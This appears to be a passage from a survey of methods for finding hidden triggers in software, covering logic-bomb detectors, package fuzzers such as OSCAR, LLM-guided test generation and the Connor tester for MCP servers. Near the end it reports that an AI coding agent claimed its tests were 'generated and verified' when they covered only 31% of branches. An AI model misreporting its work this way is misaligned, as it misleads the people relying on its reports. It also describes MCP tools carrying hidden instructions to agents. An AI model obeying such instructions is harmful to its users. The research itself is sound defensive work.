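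The first test used 508,122 apps chosen at random from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps. TSOpen finished analyzing 405,810 of them, taking 21 seconds each on average, and flagged 99,651. That was too many to check by hand, so Samhi and Bartel used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They counted a flagged app as a false alarm if none of these programs labeled it malicious. By this measure, false alarms made up 17.2% of all the apps analyzed. The true figure is probably higher, because a malicious app can still have a harmless trigger.

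The second test was closer to the original. The first team had lost its list of harmless apps, so Samhi and Bartel collected 11,338 new ones with the same mix of time, location and message functions. TSOpen finished analyzing 7,297 and flagged 3,099. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 27.3%, which counts the apps TSOpen failed to analyze as cleared. Among the apps it did analyze, the rate is 42%, falling to 23.3% if TSOpen ignores code from common libraries.

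| Apps still under suspicion | TriggerScope, of 9,313 | TSOpen, of 7,297 |
|---|---|---|
| With a narrow condition | 462 (5%) | 4,824 (66%) |
| With a sensitive operation behind it | 117 (1.3%) | 3,636 (50%) |
| After the last filter | 35 (0.4%) | 3,099 (42%) |

### Why the two results differ

Samhi and Bartel varied many settings to look for the cause. The age of the apps, the time limit and the method of tracing calls between functions made little difference, but the list of sensitive functions mattered much more. The original list was not public, so they rebuilt it from the same two sources and got 12,755 functions. Many of these are routine, and the most common one in TSOpen's alarms displays text on the screen.

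Getting the false alarm rate down to 0.38% required removing more than 11,500 functions at random, about 90% of the list. TSOpen would then have missed 70% to 95% of malicious apps, compared with 46% with the full list. Looking only at code in the app's own package also brought the rate down to 0.3%, but in some apps this ignored more than 93% of the code.

Samhi and Bartel doubt that the list explains the whole difference, and the table supports them, since the two systems differ by a factor of 13 in the first row, before either uses the list. One possible reason is how they treat elapsed time. TriggerScope numbers each reading of the clock, which helps it distinguish a fixed date from a recurring interval. TSOpen flagged an app called TrackMe for comparing the current time with 15, but the code first subtracts a stored date to check whether a 15-day trial has ended. TSOpen also flagged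 card.io, a library for scanning payment cards, because the library keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out.

The replication doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong, because nobody has reported running both systems on the same harmless apps, and TSOpen may contain errors of its own. On the three malicious apps that the original team shared, TSOpen found the same triggers as TriggerScope, plus an extra one in Holy Colbert. But the published description was clearly not enough to reproduce the low false-alarm rate.

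### Judging the condition and the behavior together

Samhi and Bartel also found harmless and malicious apps with the same kind of condition. An app called LittlePhoto waits for a text message with certain content, then lets the sender install other apps and collect information about the phone. Exam Tool, which helps students cheat, also waits for a certain text, but only makes the phone vibrate in a pattern that encodes the answers. The two conditions are equally narrow, and both apps call functions on the sensitive list.

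The researchers conclude that separating the trigger from the behavior it activates produces false alarms, so TSOpen is not suitable for detecting logic bombs automatically. It did work well as a guide for manual review. In a review of 200 apps, the researchers used its results to locate the malicious code in under two minutes on average.

Difuzer++, a later system, considers the condition, the behavior and the app's purpose together. In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2024) give the example of an app that reads the phone's location, which is normal for navigation but strange for a calculator. They sorted 375,135 harmless apps into 49 groups, for example by their descriptions, and trained a separate model on the triggers in each group. The models use nine features, such as how many sensitive functions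 the guarded code calls and how much the two branches differ. Difuzer++ then flags triggers that are unusual for the app's group.

Among the flagged apps that the researchers checked, using the groups raised the share with a real logic bomb from 29.7% to 58.8%. The 29.7% figure comes from apps that at least five antivirus programs had already flagged, so it would probably be lower in an ordinary app store.

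The simpler version without groups, Difuzer, also did better than a rebuilt TriggerScope. Among 102 apps that Difuzer had flagged, the researchers confirmed logic bombs in 30. The rebuilt TriggerScope flagged 37 of these apps, and 35 of those alarms were false. This sample favored Difuzer, so the researchers also checked 102 apps that the rebuilt TriggerScope had flagged. Only five of those alarms were correct, but Difuzer missed three of the five.

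### Planting known triggers

These comparisons relied on people to decide which triggers were logic bombs. For TriggerZoo, Samhi and colleagues planted the triggers themselves, so they knew which ones were. They wrote a program that picks a function in the developer's own code and inserts one of ten kinds of condition, which guards one of 14 kinds of behavior. The behavior determines the label, so a date check is malicious if it guards code that texts the phone's identification number to someone, and harmless if it guards code that displays a fixed text. The program worked on 406 of 2,000 apps, producing 240 malicious apps and 166 harmless ones.

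| Result on TriggerZoo | Difuzer | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 134 of 230 (58.3%) | 32 of 215 (14.9%) |
| Harmless apps flagged | 41 of 156 (26.3%) | 15 of 148 (10.1%) |
| Alarms that were correct | 76.6% | 68.1% |

The last row makes TSOpen look better than it is. About 59% of the apps it analyzed were malicious, so flagging apps at random would be right about 59% of the time. TSOpen flagged malicious apps only slightly more often than harmless ones, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. TSOpen looks for only three of the ten kinds of condition, which put it at a disadvantage.

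Researchers can use a collection like TriggerZoo to see which planted triggers a detector misses and to compare detectors on the same apps. Logic bombs are much rarer in an app store, so these tests can't show how many false alarms to expect there. The labels also don't account for the app's purpose. For example, TriggerZoo counts closing the app as malicious, although an expired trial version might do the same.

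### Checking against stated rules

Another approach is to define in advance what a program must never do. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies this to the controllers that run industrial machinery. In each cycle, a controller reads its sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs. The rules might be that two particular machine parts must never be on at the same time and that every cycle must finish. The system searches for inputs that break a rule, and any it finds are the trigger. If it finds none, it can sometimes prove that no input in any cycle would break the rule.

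In a test on programs modeled on a water treatment plant, the system found 149 of 150 logic bombs and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless programs. It had to approximate some of the code to handle these programs, and a stricter setting that avoids approximation found only 75 of the bombs. On a newer set of 150 bombs, detection fell to 49% because many of them repeatedly square a number and the solver ran out of time.

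For the clean-up tool, a rule could forbid deleting live files without a backup. Choosing the delete option alone would not break this rule, but answering yes, no and yes to checks 3, 5 and 7 would. But someone has to think of the rule first, and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect harm that breaks none of the stated rules.

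## OSCAR: calling every function of a package with generated arguments

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs, without needing a rule or a condition to solve. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes OSCAR, a system that fuzzes packages (bundles of code that other programs install and use). OSCAR calls the functions a package offers with generated arguments and logs actions such as deleting a file or opening a connection.

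### How a fuzzer uses coverage

The simplest fuzzers generate each input at random. Programs reject most of these inputs early. An image reader, for example, rejects any file without the right header. Mutation-based fuzzers start from a valid input and make small changes, such as flipping a bit, adding a small number or repeating a block, so most of the input stays valid.

Coverage feedback tells the fuzzer which changes to build on. Lemieux and Sen (2017), in *FairFuzz*, explain how the popular fuzzer AFL does this:

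1. The user supplies a few sample inputs, which AFL puts in a queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue, mutates it and runs the program on the result.
3. Extra code that AFL has added to the program records which branches the run takes and roughly how often.
4. If the run takes a new branch, or takes a known branch a clearly different number of times, AFL adds the mutated input to the queue. Otherwise it discards the input.
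5. AFL repeats this until the user stops it.

The queue lets AFL pass a series of checks one at a time. Suppose a program does something only if its input starts with a certain eight-byte password, and on each run the fuzzer picks one of the eight bytes at random and sets it to a random one of its 256 possible values.

If the program checks the bytes one by one, with a separate branch for each, every correct byte leads to new code. The chance that a run gets the next byte right is 1 in 8 × 256, or 1 in 2,048. The fuzzer then keeps that input and works on the following byte, so if it always mutates its best input, it needs on average about

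8 × 2,048 = 16,384 runs

At 500 runs per second, the speed that AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* recommends as a minimum, this takes 33 seconds.

If the program compares all eight bytes at once, there is only one branch. An input with seven correct bytes takes the same path as an input with none, so the fuzzer discards it. Even if the fuzzer replaced all eight bytes on every run, it would need on average

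256<sup>8</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> runs

At the same speed, this takes about 1.2 billion years.

Newer fuzzers can get past such comparisons. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) describes a fuzzer that records the two values the program compares. If one of them came from the input, the fuzzer replaces it with the other and tries again, which finds the password almost at once. This wouldn't work if the program compared a secure hash of the password, because the recorded value would be the hash. Another fuzzer, Driller, uses symbolic execution when AFL gets stuck. In file formats with checksums, a mutation nearly always makes the checksum invalid. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) lists tools that remove the checksum check from the program, much as forced execution would.

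After AFL finds the bytes an input needs to reach a rarely taken branch, it may change them again in the next mutation. Lemieux and Sen built FairFuzz, which identifies those bytes and leaves them unchanged.

### Install, import and call

Code in a package can run at three moments, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, describe for Python and JavaScript:

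- **Installation.** Python's installer, pip, runs a file called setup.py. The JavaScript installer, npm, runs any scripts that the package lists for this purpose.
- **Import.** When another program loads the package, the interpreter runs the package's starting file, including any code outside its functions.
- **A later call.** Code inside a function runs only when a program calls that function.

Attackers have a good reason to run their code at installation, because the victim doesn't have to do anything else. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,236 of the 6,420 malicious npm releases in its collection, or 82%, declare an installation script. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), which examined 370 Python packages, lists 155 cases of code that runs at installation and 25 of code that runs on import.

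A test that only installs a package misses everything that happens when the package is loaded or its functions are called. For example, the line added to postmark-mcp did nothing until an agent sent an email. Legitimate tools also do most of their work when called. An installation test of the clean-up tool would show no deletions, whether or not the tool backs up files first.

### How OSCAR works through a package

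OSCAR copies the package into a fresh Docker container, installs it, imports all its modules and then calls its functions. An earlier system, MalOSS, passed empty values to the functions it called, but a function that expects text or a list may fail immediately on these. OSCAR therefore first analyzes the source code to find each parameter's name, default value and probable type, then builds arguments from this information and random values.

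Take a small, harmless JavaScript package for keeping notes. Its single module exports, or makes available to other programs, three things:

- `countWords(text)`, a function that counts words.
- `NoteStore`, a class, which is a template for objects that combine data and functions. Its function `formats()` lists the supported file types, `add(text)` saves a note to a file, and `clear(mode)` lists the saved notes. If the mode is "erase", `clear` also deletes them. The default mode is "preview".
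- `helpers`, a plain object that contains one function, `slug(title)`, which turns a title into a file name.

OSCAR's published algorithm would process the package as follows:

1. It makes a map of the package's modules and what each one exports. It opens the map, at depth 0, and then the module's exports, at depth 1. This gives it the three items, at depth 2.
2. `countWords` is a function, and its parameter is probably text. OSCAR calls it with generated text and nothing notable happens.
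3. `NoteStore` is a class. OSCAR calls `formats` directly, because it doesn't need an object. It then creates a `NoteStore` object and calls `add` and `clear` on it. `add` writes a file, which OSCAR logs.
4. `helpers` is a plain object at depth 2. The algorithm opens plain objects only at depths 0 and 1, so it never calls `slug`.

OSCAR logs the file write because it attaches hooks to sensitive library functions. A hook is code that runs whenever a program calls a certain function, and OSCAR's hooks record the function's name and arguments. They cover functions that make network connections, operate on files or start other programs. A separate monitor, Falco, records the same kinds of action at the operating system level, in case a package avoids the usual library functions.

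OSCAR then applies written rules to decide whether the package is malicious. It ignores routine actions, such as changes to temporary folders, and flags others, such as contacting a known malicious domain or reading a password file. If a package sends personal or sensitive data to an unknown domain, a person reviews it. Anyone deciding whether to approve a tool would need the log as well as the verdict, because a legitimate tool can delete files without breaking any of these rules.

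OSCAR's algorithm is much simpler than AFL's. It has no queue, and it doesn't choose new arguments based on the code that earlier calls reached. It also takes much less time, averaging 128 seconds per npm package and 165 per Python package, whereas most AFL++ jobs are expected to run for days or weeks.

OSCAR depends on what a package exports, so it might not find an MCP server's tools if the server registers them with a library that handles the agent's requests instead of exporting them. Connor and Corvus, two systems that test tool servers, call the tools through the server's own interface.

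### A function can run without its hidden part

In the example, OSCAR calls four of the package's five functions, which is 80% function coverage. But it probably runs only one of the two branches in `clear`. Whether OSCAR passes the default mode or some random text, `clear` lists the notes and deletes nothing. A tester who saw in the log that `clear` ran without deleting a file might let agents use it without approval.

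More random calls would help only slowly, because just one of the 26<sup>5</sup> (about 11.9 million) five-letter combinations of lowercase letters is "erase". Coverage feedback wouldn't speed this up if the program compares the whole word at once. Recording the compared values, as AFL++ can do for the programs it tests, would reveal the word on the first call.

OSCAR would probably miss the hidden code in the fake calculator from the PyFEX study for the same reason, since it would have to pass exactly 100 as the first number.

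Zheng and colleagues report no line or branch coverage, so their results don't show how much of a typical package OSCAR runs. *LibLMFuzz* (Hardgrove and Hastings, 2025), which also calls functions automatically, has the same gap. It used a language model to write small test programs for four Linux libraries. These covered all 558 functions that the system could test, but the paper leaves branch coverage to future research.

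One advantage of OSCAR over forced execution is that it makes calls another program could also make, without overriding any checks. If a function deletes a file during the test, the tester knows that at least one set of arguments can cause this. The arguments may still be unusual, and the same call might do something different on a machine with other files or settings.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that OSCAR misses malicious code in functions with complex parameters, because it can't always build arguments that work. They expect such cases to be rare, since an attacker who wants many victims has little reason to make the code hard to trigger. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of the malicious npm releases they studied, which gives this argument some support. However, the argument doesn't apply to legitimate tools. A database tool may need a working connection, a table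 name and a valid query before it can delete anything, and its developer has no reason to make these conditions easy for a fuzzer to meet.

### Results on npm and PyPI

Zheng and colleagues tested OSCAR on 500 malicious and 1,500 popular harmless packages from each registry. They compared it with six tools that examine packages without running them, including the three in this table.

| Detector | npm: malicious packages caught | npm: false alarms | PyPI: malicious packages caught | PyPI: false alarms |
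|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 459 | 3 | 423 | 4 |
| GuardDog | 338 | 28 | 472 | 61 |
| SAP | 418 | 45 | 431 | 163 |
| Amalfi | 428 | 17 | Not tested | Not tested |

OSCAR caught more malicious packages on npm than the other tools tested. On PyPI it caught fewer than GuardDog and SAP but raised far fewer false alarms. Besides complex parameters, the researchers attribute its misses to malware for other operating systems (OSCAR's sandbox runs Linux), packages that detect the sandbox, and old packages that no longer install.

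These figures are of little use for judging how much calling functions helps. More than 70% of GuardDog's correct alarms on PyPI came from a single rule about packages that replace the normal installation command, so many of the malicious samples probably act during installation, when OSCAR needs no generated arguments. The paper doesn't report how many packages OSCAR caught only because it called their functions.

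A second test used harmless packages that look suspicious. Of these, 775 contained obfuscated (deliberately hard-to-read) code, and 738 contained code that downloads files and starts other programs. OSCAR wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 3.2% of the packages, depending on the registry and the type, while the other tools wrongly flagged between 5% and 84%. The package ctcdecode, for example, downloads files and runs commands to prepare its own installation. Three of the other tools flagged it because its code contained suspicious operations, whereas OSCAR could check what those operations did.

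A detector that runs packages can still raise many false alarms. Guo and colleagues compared 11 npm detectors, not including OSCAR, on their malicious releases and 7,288 popular harmless packages. One of them, Packj, can run a package in a sandbox in addition to its other checks. In that mode, it caught 95% of the malicious releases but also flagged 4,656 (64%) of the harmless packages. OSCAR's low false-alarm rate is therefore probably due in large part to its rules, which its developers have refined over long use.

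The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group used OSCAR to check its own copies of npm and PyPI. Between January 2023 and June 2024, OSCAR identified 10,404 malicious npm packages and 1,235 malicious PyPI packages there, which the company removed. Nearly nine in ten leaked information from the user's computer. The paper doesn't report how many packages OSCAR checked or how many false alarms the company had to review, so the false-alarm rate in daily use is unknown.

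### DySec watches only the installation

*DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) also runs Python packages in a sandbox but doesn't call their functions. It records what happens for two minutes during and just after installation, using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets a monitor observe programs from inside the core of the operating system. DySec calculates 36 measurements from the recording, such as which folders the package accessed and which connections it made, and a machine-learning model uses them to classify the package.

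The researchers collected recordings of 14,271 packages, about half of them malicious, and trained the model on most of the recordings. It classified 96% of the test packages correctly. In a later check, it flagged 11 packages that PyPI had treated as harmless. The researchers judged six of them malicious, and PyPI removed four of those. PyPI's maintainers defended the other two, including PySocks, whose purpose is to route network traffic through another computer.

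The 96% doesn't show whether DySec is better or worse than OSCAR, because the two teams tested different packages in different proportions. Installation failures caused some of OSCAR's misses, whereas DySec's model can learn from them, since about 12% of its recordings come from packages that failed to install or behaved strangely. But DySec can't record what a package does when another program imports it or calls its functions.

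A longer recording wouldn't solve this, because a function that nobody calls stays dormant. In *QUT-DV25*, a paper on the same recordings, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2025) watched 64 high-risk packages for up to ten minutes and saw no new behavior after the first two minutes. That supports a two-minute limit for code that starts by itself, although Sharp7Extend's failed writes begin only after at least half an hour. The researchers acknowledge that their recordings may miss actions that depend on a user, a command-line argument or other runtime conditions.

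In *eDySec*, the team (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2026) replaced DySec's model with a neural network. They report 99% accuracy with only 17 of the 36 measurements, and about 80% fewer errors of both kinds than DySec. They criticize OSCAR for relying on fixed rules, which may miss new kinds of attack. A trained model may well adapt better, but eDySec still learns from the same installation recordings, so it has no information about what the packages' functions do when a program calls them.

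## ConcoLixir: language models that propose test inputs

OSCAR's random arguments would probably never include "erase", the word that makes the note-keeping package delete its notes. A language model given the source code can take the word from the condition and propose it immediately. It can also write a valid date, web address or configuration file. Random mutation usually makes such inputs invalid, and a solver can produce them only if it has a model of the library that parses them.

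*Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) adds a language model to PyCT, a concolic tester for Python. PyCT searches much as MineSweeper does, by reversing one recorded condition at a time and solving for a new input. This often fails in Python when a program passes a value to a library, because the library may return an ordinary value with no symbolic link to the input. PyCT then can't work out which input would change a later branch. Text patterns, file formats and hashes are also hard for solvers. Even when the solver succeeds, its new inputs may run only lines that earlier inputs already reached.

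### A clean-up function, step by step

Suppose a clean-up function takes two arguments, a text containing settings in the common format JSON and a numeric confirmation code. It reads the settings with a library that returns ordinary values. It deletes files only if the action in the settings is "purge" and 7 × code + 5 equals 86,420. ConcoLixir's published algorithm could proceed like this:

1. ConcoLixir analyzes the source code without running it. It collects the conditions, the fixed values in them (including "purge") and up to 50 paths.
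2. It sends this material to the language model and requests a list of inputs that together reach every line. The model might propose settings with the action "purge" and the code 1234. ConcoLixir discards any reply it can't read as a list of values.
3. It runs the function on each proposed input while collecting symbolic conditions. The "purge" settings pass the first check, and the run stops at the check on the code.
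4. The solver works out that the code must be 12,345. But the recorded condition contains nothing about the settings, so ConcoLixir uses its default settings for the next run, which stops at the first check.
5. If the solver gives up on a condition or returns an error, ConcoLixir shows the model the source code and the lines still missing and requests another input. It doesn't ask the model to solve the failed condition.
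6. When the conditions run out, or several runs in a row add no new lines, ConcoLixir sends the model the missing lines and the recent inputs. These now include the right settings in one input and the right code in another. If the model combines them, the next run reaches the deletion.

ConcoLixir can repeat the last step up to three times at the end of the search, stopping if a round adds nothing. After a successful round, the solver gets up to 20 more attempts to explore from the new inputs.

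### Confirming each input by running it

ConcoLixir runs every usable input the model proposes and measures which lines that input reaches, so the model never has to decide whether a path is feasible. When progress has stalled, only an input that reaches new lines keeps the search going. After a solver failure, an input that reaches no new lines can also keep the search going, because it can still supply conditions for the solver to work on.

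A wrong guess by the model therefore wastes time, but it can't make an impossible effect look possible. As with OSCAR, if a run deletes a file, the analyst has an input that causes the deletion.

### What the model added

Chen and colleagues tested ConcoLixir on 119 functions, with ten runs each. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the average share of lines covered.

| Functions tested | PyCT alone | Model's first inputs alone | ConcoLixir |
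|---|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the test | 84.6% | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| 22 from six Python libraries | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 from a mathematics package and a file-format package | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |

One function in the first group looks for phone numbers, email addresses and dates in a text. PyCT alone covered 31.6% of it, while the model's first inputs covered all of it. Another function checks a list of transactions for anomalies. PyCT alone covered 46.2% of that function, the model's inputs covered 70.8%, and the two together covered 91.5%. The second case is better evidence for combining the methods, since PyCT couldn't add any coverage in the first.

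In the largest group, ConcoLixir covered only 1.4 percentage points more than the model's first inputs alone. In a later rerun, the difference was 8.3 points, so it is unclear how much the rest of the system adds for functions in this group.

The model also lowered coverage of some functions. PyCT alone fully covered three functions that calculate a health risk, a shipping rate and a user's access rights, while ConcoLixir covered 86.7%, 87.5% and 77.0% of them, respectively. The model's inputs failed at an early check and used up part of the limited search before the solver reached the later branches. An analyst could avoid this loss by also running PyCT alone, which took less than a second for each of the three functions.

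All 1,190 runs cost $1.63 in model fees. Running time was a bigger drawback. On the functions from six libraries, ConcoLixir took 35 seconds per run, compared with 1.9 seconds for PyCT alone. More time would probably not have helped PyCT much, because it stops when it has no conditions left or has made 50 attempts.

These results measure line coverage, so a line counted as covered may still contain a branch that never ran. Chen and colleagues also caution that the results are evidence about generating inputs, not about finding faults. The paper reports no test on deliberately hidden code.

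### LLM-C: a model that ranks paths

LLM-C, a concolic tester for Java described in *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026), gives the model more influence over the search. It uses GPT-5.1 to rank the unexplored paths by how likely they are to reveal a bug or new behavior. If the solver can't satisfy a path's conditions, the model suggests an easier version, for example by replacing an exact value with a range. If this fails too, the model writes a new input itself.

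An input that satisfies the easier conditions may not follow the intended path, so LLM-C runs it and records the path it takes. There is no similar check on the model's ranking of branches. A branch that the model rates as uninteresting may stay at the bottom of the list until time runs out, and the model could well rate a branch with a hidden trigger that way. Eslamimehr acknowledges that a model's biases could make it ignore certain kinds of path.

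Each method had one hour per program. The table shows average branch coverage.

| Method | Ten synthetic programs | One financial application |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 45.2% | 38.1% |
| Genetic algorithm, which evolves a set of inputs | 68.9% | 55.4% |
| Classical concolic testing | 75.6% | 62.3% |
| LLM-C | 91.3% | 85.7% |

LLM-C also called the solver 43% less often and had 80% fewer solver timeouts. The abstract mentions "real-world Fintech applications", but the only one tested was a simplified open-source program for processing transactions. The paper also gives inconsistent results for that program. According to the text, classical testing reached 80% branch coverage in 55 minutes, but the results table gives 62.3% after a full hour. If the text is right, LLM-C's lead on the only realistic program is much smaller than the table suggests. The classical tester also followed each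 path as deep as it could before trying others, which can be a slow way to cover branches.

### ReDig: learning from a run that missed

ConcoLixir shows the model which lines its inputs missed, but not why. *Refining LLM-based Directed Test Input Generation via Runtime Value Feedback* (Han and Hong, 2026) describes ReDig, a system for C and C++ programs that also gives the model values from inside the failed run. ReDig starts with one target line. The model writes a short script that creates an input file, and ReDig runs the program on it. If the run misses the target, the model lists up to five values to inspect. A debugger, which can pause a program and read its data, collects them for the next attempt.

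In one example, the target line in an audio library loads the next page of a sound file once the program has used all the packets (small pieces of sound) in its buffer. The model first made a file with one packet, on the assumption that the buffer would start empty. The debugger showed that one packet was still waiting when the program checked the buffer. The model then made a file with two packets on separate pages. The first call used up the waiting packet, so the buffer was empty at the second call, which loaded the next page.

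This resembles a tool that changes after several calls, because reaching the target line depended on what an earlier call had done. ReDig reached that line in three of four such case studies, at a total cost of $3.26 with GPT-5.4.

In a larger test with GPT-5, ReDig reproduced 24 of 59 known crashes. It reproduced 17 with its first set of inputs and only 7 of the remaining 42, or one in six, after receiving feedback from failed runs. Some of those 7 may not be due to the feedback, since the researchers didn't test whether the same number of extra attempts without it would have worked.

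An earlier system, DrillAgent, reproduced 15 of the 59. The comparison is weak because DrillAgent used different models and could spend at most $1.50 per crash, while ReDig spent $3.90 on average when it ran all its rounds.

ReDig also received the type of crash and the code of the functions leading to it, and the researchers knew that a suitable input existed. GPT-5 may even have seen public reports of the crashes in training. An analyst looking for unknown triggers has none of these advantages. The method suits a later stage better, when forced execution has exposed a deletion and the analyst wants to know whether a real input can reach it.

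### Unit tests without a solver

Models can also write whole unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check the result. Panta, a tool for Java, shows the model which paths its tests have missed and asks for more, without using a solver. In *NEUROTESTGEN*, Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran Panta with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 130 classes from 14 open-source projects. The tests covered 91.7% of lines and 87.2% of branches.

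The researchers' own system adds a solver for numerical conditions and has a model work out inputs for the rest, which raised branch coverage only from 87.2% to 88.9%. With the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same additions raised it from 65.2% to 70.9%. Changing the model improved Panta's branch coverage by 22 percentage points, far more than the additions did with either model.

*PALM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that lists a program's paths for the model. The method increased path coverage with GPT-4o-mini, but asking for tests directly worked better with the stronger o4-mini.

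The best result came from running the full system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $904, or about $7 per class. Unit tests can call internal code directly with made-up objects, so reaching a branch in a unit test doesn't show that an agent could reach it by calling a tool.

### Large programs and unfamiliar code

The 14 projects are well-known public code. Zhang and colleagues discarded the existing tests before they started, but the model may have seen those tests in training.

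In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis had GPT-4o-mini write tests for all the classes in six Java projects, three of which began after the model's training data ended. With a plain prompt and repeated repairs, the tests covered 39% to 50% of branches in the three older projects and 27% to 33% in the newer ones. Six projects are too few to tell whether memorization or ordinary differences in difficulty explain the gap, and current models would probably score higher on all six. Still, *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) also concludes that tests leaked into training data inflate such scores.

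Language models also have trouble writing tests for code inside large projects. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,642 functions from real projects in five programming languages. Tests from the best model for each language covered 12% of lines in Rust, 14% in Ruby, 32% in Julia, 42% in PHP and 44% in Go. A major cause of the low coverage was that the models called functions that didn't exist or misused real ones.

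Coding agents can run their tests and fix such mistakes, but they tend to stop too soon. In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) told Google's agent Gemini CLI to maximize test coverage of 80 complex Java classes. Its tests covered 43.8% of branches on average after one round and 70.2% after eight. With an automatic supervisor that chose when to continue, analyze the code further or stop, coverage reached 74.7%. In one case, the agent reported that it had "generated and verified" its tests when they covered only 31% of the branches. Testers should therefore measure coverage themselves rather than rely on an agent's report.

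An analyst testing a remote tool has a harder job, with only a description to work from. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a similar position by having them write tests for 165 applications from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of each application that broke one requirement each. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, detected 55.5% of these faults, and GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1%. Results tended to be worse for longer specifications. These figures are probably optimistic for real tools, because their descriptions are usually much shorter and may leave out side effects.

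### Common branches and rare ones

Tests can have high average coverage and still favor ordinary inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 14,320 test files that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for 895 complex Java functions. They checked whether the working tests included the values most likely to expose unusual behavior.

| Kind of argument value | Cases in which the tests included it |
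|---|---|
| Each answer to a yes/no option | about 93% |
| Empty text or an empty list | 38.8% |
| A missing value | 34.8% |
| A negative number | 23.8% |

The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers' program couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments.

The models did better when the code spelled out the value. If a function compared its input with a fixed string, GPT-5.4's tests included that string in 79% to 86% of cases, depending on the prompt. Language models are therefore well suited to finding triggers like "erase".

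The tests scored lowest on error-handling code, at 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for ordinary "if" statements. A test got credit only if it failed when the researchers changed the code's behavior, so some low scores may come from tests that reached the code but didn't check what it did.

Language models can also miss faults that only a combination of inputs triggers. In one TestSuiteBench example, a program had to accept several file names, and the faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one name and missed the fault. Tests could miss the danger in the clean-up tool with ten checks in the same way, because it destroys live files only after a certain combination of answers.

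Models can help with much rarer triggers when a solver handles part of the task, as in Bouras and Mechtaev's system. But that system was tested on tiny programs, and none of the studies in this section tested for hidden triggers in large, unfamiliar ones.

Better inputs can't always trigger error-handling code, because the trigger is often a full disk or a lost connection rather than an argument value. Injecting errors during a run, as PyFEX does, would probably reach more of this code, but the analyst would then have to check whether the same errors could happen in real use.

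## Connor and Corvus: testing tool servers through their own interface

ConcoLixir and most of the systems before it need a tool's code. A tester with only a running MCP server can still request the tool list, call the tools and read the replies, as an agent does.

A tester can sometimes find a trigger in a tool's input schema. Suppose the note-keeping package were a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. If its schema listed "preview" and "erase" as the permitted modes, a tester would know to try both, but would have to guess if the schema described the mode only as text. Error replies can also help, because under the MCP specification a tool should explain problems such as a wrongly formatted date so that a language model can correct the call. A tester can use the same explanations.

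If the server runs on the tester's own machine, a sandbox can also record its effects on the system. With a remote server, the tester sees only the replies and how long they take. If a remote email tool sent a blind copy to a stranger, as postmark-mcp did, the reply would look normal. The tester can't measure code coverage either, because that requires access to the code. The tester can count how many tools and schema options the test has tried, but a server could pass a test of every tool with most of its code still dormant.

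Some tools work only when called in a certain order. The July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. If it has to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, it should return an identifier for the client to include in later calls. A fuzzer that generates the identifier itself will probably get only an error.

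### Connor: comparing each step with the tool's purpose

*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes Connor, a system that looks for servers whose behavior doesn't fit their stated purpose. Connor tests local servers by both reading their code and calling their tools.

1. Connor checks the command that starts the server. If a language model judges the command malicious, Connor stops before running anything.
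2. A model reads each tool's description and input schema. It separates the tool's purpose from any hidden instructions to the agent.
3. From the name and purpose, a model writes several user requests. They all ask for the same thing in different ways. For example, one might be a direct order, while another describes a goal or mentions the tool by name.
4. An agent works on each request in a simulated host. It can call the server's tools and 13 built-in ones, which do things like run commands, read files and search the web.
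5. After each step, Connor identifies the server functions that ran. It extracts the lines related to their inputs, their results and any sensitive operations, and a model summarizes what these lines do and under what conditions.
6. A model compares the step with the tool's purpose, taking earlier steps into account. It allows the step, issues a warning or blocks it. A block ends the test and marks the server as malicious.

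The history matters because harm can be spread over several steps. A tool that reads a password file and a tool that sends a web request may each look acceptable alone, but the combination is not acceptable if the request contains the password.

The summaries in step 5 give Connor information about branches that the agent's calls didn't take. For example, if the agent only listed the notes in the note-keeping package, the summary could still include the fact that the same function deletes notes in "erase" mode.

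When Huang and colleagues removed these summaries, the share of malicious servers that Connor caught fell from 91.1% to 28.4%. Most of its success therefore comes from reading the code, and the calls mainly determine which functions it reads. A tester couldn't expect similar results from a remote server whose code they can't read.

### What Connor caught and missed

The researchers tested Connor on 134 malicious servers and 130 harmless ones. They had written 114 of the malicious servers themselves and took the other 20 from earlier work. They then ran Connor and three existing scanners on 1,672 more servers from public marketplaces.

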